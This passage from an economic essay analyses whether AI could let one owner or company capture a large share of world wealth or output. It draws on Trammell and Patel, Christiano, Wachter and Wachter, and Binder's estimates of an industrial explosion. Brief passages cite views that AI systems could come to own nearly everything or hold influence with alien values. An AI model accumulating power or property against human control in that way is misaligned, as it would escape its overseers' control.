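Raising the money is also a problem, because the buyer's own wealth is mostly shares, and selling them can lower their price. When Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, the deal used about $13 billion of bank loans, and he sold more than $20 billion of Tesla shares that year. Tesla's share price fell by about two-thirds, though only partly because of his sales. The purchase price equaled about 5% of his present fortune.

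Many owners won't sell at any ordinary price. Nairametrics notes that the Walton family controls nearly 45% of Walmart, so a hostile bidder would need almost all the remaining shares to get a majority. The same article mentions a reported $110 billion takeover of the media company Warner Bros. Discovery. Buying half of the world's capital stock would take about 1,800 deals of that size, many of them with governments. The IMF estimated in 2020 that state-owned companies had $45 trillion of assets, and the Saudi state and its investment fund own more than 95% of Aramco. Governments can also block foreigners from buying private companies that they consider important for national security.

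Merger law is a weaker limit than it may seem, because competition authorities examine one market at a time. Under American guidelines from 2023, for example, a merger is presumed illegal if it would give a firm more than 30% of a market and make that market noticeably more concentrated. A buyer could own a fifth of every industry, and therefore a fifth of the economy, while staying below that threshold in every market. Few countries have rules against this, though a 2013 Israeli law limits pyramids of listed companies to two layers and requires officials to consider concentration across the whole economy. Other governments could pass similar laws well before a single buyer reached 10%, since purchases on that scale would take years and be hard to hide.

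### How fast saving raises a share

An owner who can't buy out the others could still outgrow them by earning more or spending less. Suppose that the owner's wealth grows d percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. If s is the owner's share of all wealth, the ratio of the owner's wealth to everyone else's is s/(1 − s). This ratio, the odds, grows as e^(dt), however fast total wealth is growing. Getting from a share s₀ to a share s₁ therefore takes

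t = (1/d) × ln[ (s₁/(1 − s₁)) ÷ (s₀/(1 − s₀)) ].

From 1%, an advantage of five points a year takes about 92 years to reach half. From Musk's 0.15%, it takes 130.

| Yearly advantage | From 0.15% to 50% | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 650 years | 240 years | 460 years | 919 years |
| 5 points | 130 years | 48 years | 92 years | 184 years |
| 10 points | 65 years | 24 years | 46 years | 92 years |
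| 20 points | 33 years | 12 years | 23 years | 46 years |

The advantage is whatever remains after spending, taxes, gifts and bad investments, and over long periods it has been small. The rise in the top 0.001%'s share from 4% to 6% over 30 years implies that their wealth grew about 1.4 points a year faster than everyone else's. At that rate, the group would need about another 190 years to own half of the world's wealth.

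Billionaires have recently done better than that. Eastern Eye's *Billionaire wealth doubles in a decade as global fortunes approach $20trn* (2026) reports that their combined wealth rose by almost 25% in the latest year. All personal wealth grew by 10.8% in 2025, the fastest rate since 2017, and by less than 5% in each of the two years before, according to UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026). But a single year of rising share prices is a poor guide to the next century. The number of billionaires also rose by 13%, so some of the increase belongs to people who were not in the group a year earlier. Self-made billionaires still hold more than two-thirds of the total, so most of today's great fortunes did not grow out of older ones.

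Old fortunes can end up far smaller than compound returns alone would have made them. If Rockefeller's $900 million of 1913 had earned 10% a year, roughly the long-run return on American shares, and nobody had taxed, spent or given away any of it, it would now be about $43 trillion, or 7% of world wealth. Forbes has put the family's actual fortune at around $10 billion. Rockefeller gave away hundreds of millions of dollars himself, and taxes, spending and a growing number of heirs reduced the rest.

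### Christiano on patient investors

People have debated for more than a decade whether AI would stop these losses. *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) begins with a deliberately naive model in which people use this year's resources to produce next year's, and whoever controls the old resources controls the new ones. Patient investors put everything back into production while other people spend what they have, so the investors' share grows until they hold nearly everything. After that, the distribution among them hardly changes. In this model, a windfall of 1% of all resources could remain 1% for a very long time.

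Christiano, an AI researcher, thinks that the model fails today because people are the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation of them. He gives four reasons:

- Children don't reliably share their parents' values, and people's own values change as they age.
- Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of its output, because most output goes to wages.
- Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes.
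- Owners die, and their successors and managers want somewhat different things.

The second reason has a large effect over time. If everybody saved the same fraction of their income, an owner with 1% of capital would make only 0.3% of new investment, so the owner's share of capital would keep shrinking.

Christiano argues that machine intelligence could reverse all four. Owners could choose the values of the machines they build. An owner of 1% of the machines would also receive 1% of what used to be wages. A machine that shared its owner's values could manage the fortune indefinitely. He also suggests that machines might gain political representation in some countries, and those that shared an owner's values would then have no reason to vote to tax the fortune away.

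The political step is the least convincing. Human voters would have to give the vote to machines built to agree with their rich owners. Voters would have obvious reasons to refuse. The argument about values also depends on developers being able to make machines want what their owners want. Christiano himself worries that much of the influence could pass to machines with alien values, and he calls the whole argument plausible but far from certain.

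Even if all four steps are right, the model doesn't lead to one person owning half of the world. Shares stop changing once the impatient owners have spent theirs. Someone who starts with 0.15% has no advantage over equally patient investors who earn the same returns, so his share stays near what it was when the impatient owners ran out. To outgrow the other patient investors, he would also need higher returns.

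### The debate over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

Trammell and Patel give reasons why returns would differ. If everyone had the same tax rate, saving rate and return on investment, and nobody suffered shocks, they think full automation would leave income inequality very high but stable. They suggest a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The American figure before redistribution is 0.42, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

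But rich people tend to save more and to earn higher returns. Large American university endowments earned higher returns than small ones between 1980 and 2010, which the economist Thomas Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Small savers can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Today, new entrepreneurs regularly become richer than the heirs of old ones. In Trammell and Patel's scenario this would stop, because the entrepreneurs would be machines that investors own and pass on to their children. The owners could also use trusts to keep their children from spending the money quickly.

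Attitudes to risk would matter too. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to bet or invest to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. An investor who follows it takes large risks but never stakes everything on one outcome. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

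Faster growth would shorten the time an owner needs to build a large share by saving. Suppose that all income comes from capital, and that one owner reinvests 95% of it while everyone else reinvests 70%. If the return is 5% a year, the owner's capital grows 1.25 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and going from 1% to half of all capital takes 368 years. If robots that build robots raise the return to 50%, the same reinvestment rates give a gap of 12.5 points, and reaching half takes 37 years. Small differences in saving that hardly matter over a lifetime now could then decide who owns most of the world's capital within a generation or two.

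Albrecht objects that labour's share of income would reach zero only in the extreme cases where machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital keeps accumulating forever. Unlimited accumulation requires the return on new machines to stay above what savers demand, perhaps 3% to 5% a year after depreciation, however many machines there are. Scarce land or energy could push the return below that, and so could rapid progress, which makes last year's machines obsolete. For example, a $100,000 robot that loses 30% of its value each year has to earn $35,000 a year to match a bond that returns 5%. Albrecht thinks capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%.

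This is a good objection to the claim that workers would end up with nothing, but a weaker one to the claim that ownership could become concentrated. If capital received 70% of income, someone who owned half the capital would still receive 35% of world output. Ownership also needn't become more equal when accumulation stops. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested that if some people are more patient than others, the most patient will eventually own all the capital, even in an economy that has stopped growing, because returns fall until only they are still willing to save. This can't happen in Albrecht's model, because all of its savers are equally patient.

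Trammell himself has since questioned the premise of full automation. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he points out that some goods are "human-intrinsic". Concertgoers, for example, are paying partly for human performers. If the rich spent a fifth of their income on such goods, people would continue to earn at least a fifth of all income, and those who saved could buy some capital.

An anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, goes further than Trammell and Patel. It argues that large companies become slow and careless because their managers can't pay attention to everything, but an AI manager could copy itself as often as necessary. The fastest-growing conglomerate would then merge with its rivals or outinvest them until only one company was left. This is possible, but such a company could have millions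 of shareholders. Control would depend on the votes attached to their shares and on who gave the AI its instructions.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep tax on capital. By the share-growth formula, an extra tax of d percent a year on the leader's wealth would cancel the leader's advantage. They expect the tax to be difficult to collect, because owners can move new investment to a country with lower taxes. At a return of 5% a year, this would take nearly a decade to leave twice as much of an owner's capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At 100%, it would take less than a year. Governments would therefore have to agree on the tax in advance, but a country that expected to attract most of the capital would have little reason to do so.

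The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusions follow from their assumptions, but he finds it absurd to assume that humans will keep control of machines far more capable than themselves, or that the law will respect property claims of any size forever. If AI systems could own property, he argues, they would be the best investors and would soon own nearly everything. He also expects that voters who still had real power would tax or confiscate extreme fortunes. The history of large fortunes supports him on confiscation. The Japanese families had legal title to a quarter of their country's corporate capital, and they lost most of it within a few years of losing the state's protection.

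## How much of world output the sellers of AI could capture

A company that sells AI could collect part of the world's income without owning the factories and offices that earn it. So far the sellers collect very little. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annualised revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The total, about $131 billion, is 0.10% of gross world product.

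Annualised revenue is partly a projection. OpenAI calculates it by adding its active subscriptions to a year's worth of usage at the recent rate, and outsiders have misjudged the result. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected earlier reports of about $70 billion. Sales already made are a safer measure. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026) and OpenAI had $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), though The Straits Times cautions that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Four such quarters would bring in a combined $108 billion, or 0.08% of GWP.

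AI developers' value added is much smaller than their revenue because they rent most of their computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing. That leaves at most $7.3 billion of value added, about 0.01% of world output in those six months. Counting research as investment, as national statisticians do, would add several billion dollars, but the share would still be only a few hundredths of a percent.

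The companies that build data centres spend far more than the AI developers earn. According to Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 forecast equals 0.6% of GWP and more than 2% of world investment. Some of the spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, but almost all of the increase since 2023 is for AI.

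### What the builders seem to expect

Wachter and Wachter use this spending to work out how productive the builders must expect AI to become. Their model divides the American economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector produces

Y = z^(1−α) K^α,

where Y is output, K is capital, z is productivity and α is one-third. Companies invest until another dollar of capital earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that investors demand. In this model, the capital they want is proportional to productivity, so if they try to triple their capital they must believe that productivity has tripled.

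AI servers last about four years, so spending of $155 billion a year was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the five companies are on course to invest $2,452 billion. The model treats this as one jump in the first year, to m times the old stock, followed by three years of replacing a quarter of the new stock each year. Solving for m gives

m = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

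The companies are therefore investing as though AI productivity had risen by a factor of 2.7. Wachter and Wachter then allow for up to two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance. They chose 50% to express maximum uncertainty, not as a forecast.

The AI sector starts at 3.1% of the American economy. If its output multiplies by 2.7 and the rest of the American economy stays the same size, the sector produces about 8.3 units beside 96.9 units of other output, a share of about 8%. The last column of the table converts the results to shares of world output by assuming that the rest of the world does not grow and has no AI sector.

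| Further jumps | Chance | AI's share of US output | Extra US growth by 2030 | AI's share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8.0% | 5% | 2.1% |
| One | 50% | 19.0% | 20% | 5.5% |
| Two | 25% | 38.7% | 58% | 13.6% |

These shares belong to the whole sector, including data centres, and many companies would divide them. The shares also depend on managers being right. Telecoms companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and Wachter and Wachter accept that AI could be a similar bubble. They add that companies racing for a market that only one can win will together build too much. When they repeat the calculation for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor, the implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

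More seriously for the present question, AI output in this model never gets cheaper relative to other goods, whereas its actual price has fallen steeply. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a paper by Anton Korinek and other economists described in the newsletter Import AI, puts the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025. The paper estimates that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by 2,271% that year, while spending on computing rose from $90 billion to $219 billion. If output multiplied by 24 while spending multiplied by 2.4, a unit of AI work cost about a tenth as much as the year before. Sellers can therefore do a rapidly growing share of the world's work while receiving a share of its income that is much smaller than their share of the work.

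### The most a seller could charge

Half of GWP, about $64 trillion, pays for human labour. Suppose that AI can do half of that work, worth $32 trillion at current wages. Buyers won't pay more for AI than they would pay people for the same work, so even a monopolist could charge no more than $32 trillion, or 25% of GWP. If a rival offers the same work at a fifth of the wage, the seller can charge at most $6.4 trillion, or 5% of GWP. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how much of the world's work AI will be able to do by any given date.

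In general, the ceiling on a seller's revenue is

R = L × a × min(1, q × r),

where L is the world's labour income, a is the fraction of that work that AI can do, and r is the rival's price as a fraction of the wage. The factor q is how much more buyers would pay for the seller's work than for the rival's. If the seller's AI makes fewer mistakes and buyers think its work is worth twice as much, q is 2 and the ceiling rises from $6.4 trillion to $12.8 trillion. The table shows the ceiling as a share of GWP when the two products are equally good.

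| Rival's price | AI can do $8 trillion of work | $32 trillion | $64 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 6.3% | 25% | 50% |
| Half the wage | 3.1% | 12.5% | 25% |
| A fifth of the wage | 1.3% | 5% | 10% |
| A twentieth of the wage | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

The share of world output a seller of AI could capture depends as much on its rival's price as on what its AI can do. If a seller's AI can do all human work but a rival charges a twentieth of the human wage, the most the seller could capture is less than the most a monopolist could capture with AI that can do an eighth of human work.

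The ceiling applies to revenue, out of which the seller has to pay its suppliers. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a seller with revenue of $6.4 trillion would have value added of at most $2.9 trillion, or 2.3% of GWP. Wages, which set the upper limit on the price of AI, could also fall as AI replaced people. The monopolist would then have to lower its price or sell less AI.

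Companies often ignore these limits when they estimate the size of their markets. In its share prospectus, the rocket and AI company SpaceX put the AI market at $26.5 trillion. Wachter and Wachter point out that $22.7 trillion of this is an outside estimate of the entire digital economy. A shop that takes orders online belongs to the digital economy, but it would pay an AI company only a small part of its sales.

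### When cheaper AI means more revenue

The $6.4 trillion ceiling assumes that buyers want the same amount of work at any price, but they normally buy more when the price falls. OpenAI told investors that lower prices for its cheaper models had increased usage, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier.

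The share of world output that sellers of AI could capture depends on whether the work AI does can substitute for the work it can't do. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a model in which production requires many different tasks, and having more of one does little to make up for a lack of another. For example, if diagnosis became almost free, a hospital would still need nurses and operating theatres. It would order more diagnoses but spend a smaller share of its budget on them.

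Suppose AI does a fraction b of all tasks at a price r, measured as a fraction of the old wage, and the prices of the other tasks stay the same. AI's share of total spending on tasks is then

s = b r^(1−σ) / (b r^(1−σ) + 1 − b),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. It is zero if buyers need every task in fixed proportions. If AI does half of all tasks, its share of the spending is as follows.

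| Elasticity σ | AI costs a fifth of the wage | AI costs a hundredth of the wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 83% | 99% |

The 17% in the first row is the $6.4 trillion case as a share of $38.4 trillion. When the elasticity is below one, falling prices shrink AI's share, and more of the income goes to whoever does the remaining tasks. If it is above one, AI's share grows as its price falls, until AI accounts for most spending. Trammell and Korinek's task model uses a value below one, which fits the history of farming and manufacturing. Both became far more productive while shrinking as a share of spending in rich countries.

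Programming currently seems to be an exception, because companies have found a great deal of software worth writing at a lower price. Demand may grow more slowly once they have written it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted millions of fast-working AI "geniuses", whose work Wachter and Wachter value at $52 trillion a year. They treat the AI systems as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, as much as a typical knowledge worker does now. With that many extra workers, each one's work would almost certainly be worth less.

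### Competition between developers

Innovators have usually kept very little of what their innovations were worth. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers received most of the rest through lower prices. If AI did $32 trillion of work at almost no cost, 2.2% of the benefit would be about $700 billion, or 0.55% of GWP. Nordhaus's figure is an average across all kinds of innovation, including many that rivals could copy immediately, so the leader in a field that takes billions of dollars to enter might keep more.

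Leads among AI developers have been short. OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic. Its sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, but its annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months, largely because customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, roughly the same rate as OpenAI's. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leaders. Buyers can therefore pay little more than the cost of computing for work that a slightly older model can do.

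Most customers still pay for the newest models. Anthropic earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue from models less than six months old, according to the prospectus it published before selling shares to the public, quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Buyers are willing to pay extra for quality, so q can be well above 1. But a developer that stopped improving its models for a year would lose most of that premium.

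Customers can also leave more easily than the developer can cut its costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company has to pay for the computing it has ordered. It has committed to spending $900.9 billion. The $70.7 billion due in the year after September is not much less than its annualised revenue.

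Prices are falling quickly at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI priced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter, more than its revenue, and Anthropic lost $567 million.

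Some evidence, however, suggests that AI sellers have pricing power. After paying for the computing that serves customers, Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Fierce competition would normally push the price much closer to that cost. But those 85 cents must also pay for developing the next model, without which the revenue would soon disappear. OnlyCFO calculates that if half of research spending counted as a cost of serving customers, Anthropic would keep about 55 cents.

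### How a lead could become a monopoly

The most discussed way for one seller to escape competition is to automate AI research. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that automating AI research is the company's core plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Faster research makes a lead of the same length worth more. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given AI ability has halved roughly every year. If the cost of a task halves every T months, a seller that is t months ahead has a cost advantage of

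2^(t/T).

If the computing needed for a given task halves every 12 months, a rival six months behind the leader needs about 1.4 times as much to do the same work. If automated research cut the halving time to one month, the rival would need 64 times as much.

This would increase the leader's profit more than its revenue. If the rival can still do the work at a fifth of the wage, the leader's revenue in the earlier example is still capped at $6.4 trillion, but nearly all of it is now profit. Six months later, the rival has the leader's old methods and can cut its own price by a factor of 64. To keep earning trillions, the leader would have to keep finding work that its rivals' AI can't do.

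Trammell and Korinek describe the same problem in economic models of innovation. Innovators earn unusual profits only until someone improves on their work, so faster innovation shortens monopolies. A product that earns $100 billion a year brings in $50 billion if it leads for six months, but about $8 billion if it leads for one month. The argument is weaker when the leader keeps replacing its own products, because it earns the profits on each new one. A permanent monopoly therefore requires the leader's research to stay ahead of everyone else's, and its rivals are trying to automate their research too.

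Computing power could help a leader stay ahead, since automated researchers run on the same chips as the AI that companies sell. A shortage of chips among its rivals can also let the leader charge more. Suppose that rivals charge a fifth of the wage but have only enough chips to do $8 trillion of the $32 trillion of work. Once their capacity runs out, the remaining buyers have to choose between the leader and human workers, so the leader can charge up to the full wage. That would bring in at most $24 trillion, or 19% of GWP, compared with 5% if rivals had enough chips to do all the work. Anthropic says that its customers have consistently wanted more than its computing power could supply, which may explain part of its high margin.

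No one company owns most of this computing power, though a few own much of it. In 2025 the five large builders spent about ten times as much as the AI developer xAI and the four smaller cloud companies that Wachter and Wachter also count. Amazon has the largest share of the five companies' forecast spending for 2026, at 26%, with Alphabet at 24% and Microsoft at 23%. Chinese companies own additional capacity. Scarcity also encourages companies to build more, and the five companies' spending has doubled in a year.

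The leading independent developers depend on these owners. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026) lists Anthropic's largest commitments, including $161.2 billion to the chip company Broadcom, at least $121.3 billion to Google and at least $110 billion to Amazon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it. If Claude became indispensable, these three companies could ask for higher prices for computing when their contracts ended, and the makers of chips and chipmaking equipment could bargain for part of the income from Claude.

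A developer could also keep its best models for itself. At most 27% of Anthropic's computing served customers in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A customer who pays a fifth of a worker's wage for AI that does the same work keeps the other four-fifths, at least until its competitors cut their prices. A developer that used the AI to run its own engineering firm or drug laboratory could keep the whole saving. Rivals would also find it harder to copy a model if they couldn't train their own systems on its answers.

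But a developer that kept its model private would give up sales of it, and would need the laboratories, licences and customers that established companies already have. If rival developers sold AI of similar quality to those companies, prices in their markets would fall too. Keeping a model private is therefore most profitable when no other model is nearly as good. Antitrust law and taxes could further reduce the gain.

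### Who would receive what workers now earn

The shift of income from labour to capital that Trammell and Patel expect from full automation would happen even if AI itself were cheap. In the simplest version of Trammell and Korinek's model, output is

Y = AK + BL,

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. Labour's share of income is BL / (AK + BL). Machines can build more machines, but the number of workers hardly changes, so the share falls towards zero. If machines and people started out producing equal amounts and only the machines' output grew, by 50% a year, labour's share would fall from 50% to less than 2% in ten years.

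Trammell and Korinek find that this result holds under almost all standard assumptions. One exception is an economy in which machines can build machines by themselves, but consumer goods still need human work and consumers keep spending a constant share of their money on that work. People may also keep paying for human oversight of AI and for services they want a human to provide, such as childcare and religious services. Americans still spend a lot on horses, even though motor vehicles replaced them for most purposes. Wages also do not have to fall when workers' share of output shrinks. Workers who get 2% of an economy that is 50 times larger earn as much as if they had received all of the original economy.

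This shift would not by itself make any small group dominant. If capital's share of income rose from half to all, Musk's share of world income would double, but so would the share of every other owner, including pension funds and governments. Workers without savings would lose heavily, while the owners' relative positions would stay the same.

An AI company has to earn more than the ordinary return on capital to grow richer relative to other owners. If servers and robots are for sale to everyone and several companies offer equally good AI, a pension fund can buy the machines and earn the same return as an AI company's founders. Profits above the ordinary return come from having something that others can't copy or buy, and the pricing ceiling limits those profits.

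The company's shareholders then divide those profits. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company. If it had the $6.4 trillion revenue of the earlier example and a 20% profit margin, its profit would be $1.28 trillion and the founders' part would be $128 billion, or 0.1% of GWP. But a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could largely decide how the company used the whole $1.28 trillion.

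That profit equals 1% of GWP. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI developers promise in advance to give away a substantial part of any profits above roughly that level. No company has ever earned that much, not even Aramco in 2022. Developers would have little reason to refuse while such profits seemed unlikely, and the promise would bind them if the profits came.

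The clause is weak because it depends on profit. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, but the company still made an operating loss because it spent so much on computing. Accountants deduct research spending from profit immediately. A developer that put everything it earned into better AI could produce far more than 1% of world output and owe nothing under the clause.

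## How fast an automated economy could build new capacity

A small group could realistically build a majority of the world's capital only if automated factories can multiply much faster than today's economy grows. Economies grow slowly today because new factories need new workers, who can't be manufactured. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives this as the reason people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Once a country has equipped its workers well, further growth depends mostly on new ideas that let the same people produce more, and such ideas come slowly.

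If AI and robots could do all the work, factory owners could buy workers as they buy other equipment. Most output could then go into building more factories, robots and power stations, and each round of building would make the next one larger, even without further inventions. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has tried to calculate how fast this could happen.

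### The Von Neumann growth rate

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute it.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and each machine comes with the robot that operates it. A machine in the workshop makes one new machine a year, using 10 tonnes of steel. A machine in the steelworks makes 40 tonnes of steel a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

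Suppose the economy has 1,000 machines, with 800 in the workshop and 200 making steel. The workshop makes 800 machines a year, using all 8,000 tonnes of steel that the steel machines produce. Over the same year 100 machines wear out, so the economy gains 700, a growth rate of 0.7 a year. New machines start work immediately, so growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.7 years, or about 12 months.

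No other split does as well. With 900 machines in the workshop, there is steel for only 400 new ones, and the growth rate is 0.3. With 500 in the workshop, steel piles up unused and the rate is 0.4. In general, if a workshop machine makes m machines a year, each new machine takes c tonnes of steel, a steelworks machine makes s tonnes a year and a fraction d of machines wears out each year, the maximum rate is

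g = ms / (s + cm) − d.

If poorer ore halved a steelworks machine's output to 20 tonnes a year, the growth rate would fall only from 0.70 to 0.57, because steelmaking occupies just a fifth of the machines. If robots added a tenth to the cost of each machine, the rate would be 0.63. But if every machine needed a human operator and the number of people grew by 1% a year, the number of working machines could grow by only 1% a year, no matter how many the workshop could make.

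### Binder's estimate for the American economy

A real economy makes far more than two products. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from every other. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Binder uses the American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries. He adds official figures on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has and how quickly they wear out. The maximum growth rate g then solves

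(I − A − D)x = gKx,

where x lists the output of every industry and I is the identity matrix. For each dollar of output, A gives the goods that an industry uses up, D gives what it needs to replace worn-out capital, and K gives the capital it must have. The left side is the output that remains after all those needs, and the right side is the new capital that growth at rate g requires. Only one growth rate balances the two sides with every industry producing something.

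The table gives the resulting rates per year, with doubling times in brackets. The middle column uses the central costs for robots and computing described earlier.

| How plants operate | Free labour | Central cost of machine labour | Ten times the central cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
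| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the last two rows. Even if costs were ten times as high and plants ran as they do now, it would double in about two years, compared with about 30 years for national economies in the past.

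The cost of machine labour has a small effect because robot factories and data centres would make up less than 2% of the fastest-growing economy. Construction and machinery would together make up more than a third, and machinery's share would be 16 times its share of the American economy today. Binder finds comparable rates for other rich countries.

The method assumes that doubling every input doubles output. It also leaves land, patents and software out of the capital stock, and it omits the experience staff gain by running a plant for years. Binder assumes AI would supply that skill. If new factories took years of trial and error to work well, as chip factories sometimes do, the true rate would be lower.

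### Ore, energy and waiting

Fast growth would use up the best mineral deposits first. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together these increases lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy.

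Copper could become a harder limit later. The ore miners dig contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. In an economy ten times as large, that share would approach 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. Manufacturers would have to use aluminium instead, which works for most wiring but makes motors about 30% larger.

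Oil is a more serious problem than metals. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. If oil and gas took five times as much capital to extract, the rate for round-the-clock operation would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. There is enough coal, but burning it on this scale would be disastrous for the climate.

Full electrification avoids both problems but slows growth. At the costs expected for 2030, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.50 a year with nuclear power (doubling every 17 months) and 0.45 a year with solar panels and four hours of battery storage (doubling every 18 months). The solar growth rate is too high for an economy that runs through the night, because four hours of storage would not last until morning.

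Construction delays cost more in a fast-growing economy, because materials in an unfinished factory could have been multiplying somewhere else. Suppose that capital would grow at a rate a if it started work immediately, but it takes L years to install. The growth rate is then the solution to

g = a e^(−gL).

With capital productivity of a = 0.8 and a delay of six months, growth is 0.59 a year. Doubling a to 1.6 raises growth only to 0.98, so delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. In the full model, a delay of about five weeks for equipment and six months for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66. If buildings take two years, the rate falls to 0.48.

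Six months is fast for building a factory, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Most factories take one to two years. The average delay between buying materials and finishing the factory is about half the construction time, because builders keep buying materials until just before they finish.

Binder combines these effects, assuming that operations run around the clock, that mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital, and that delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

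| Effects included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption of almost half of output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Consumption slows growth more than any physical limit in the table. An economy that reinvests half of its output takes about twice as long to double as one that reinvests everything. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for this case, which implies 10 months if the economy reinvested everything. The 14 months in the fourth row would become 28 if only half were reinvested.

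How much people would reinvest is uncertain. In the standard model of saving, a patient planner reinvests a fraction of roughly 1/η, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Most estimates of η are between 1 and 2, which would mean reinvesting at least half. Binder adds that those who consumed more would fall behind their competitors. If two countries of the same size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

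### Getting there from today's economy

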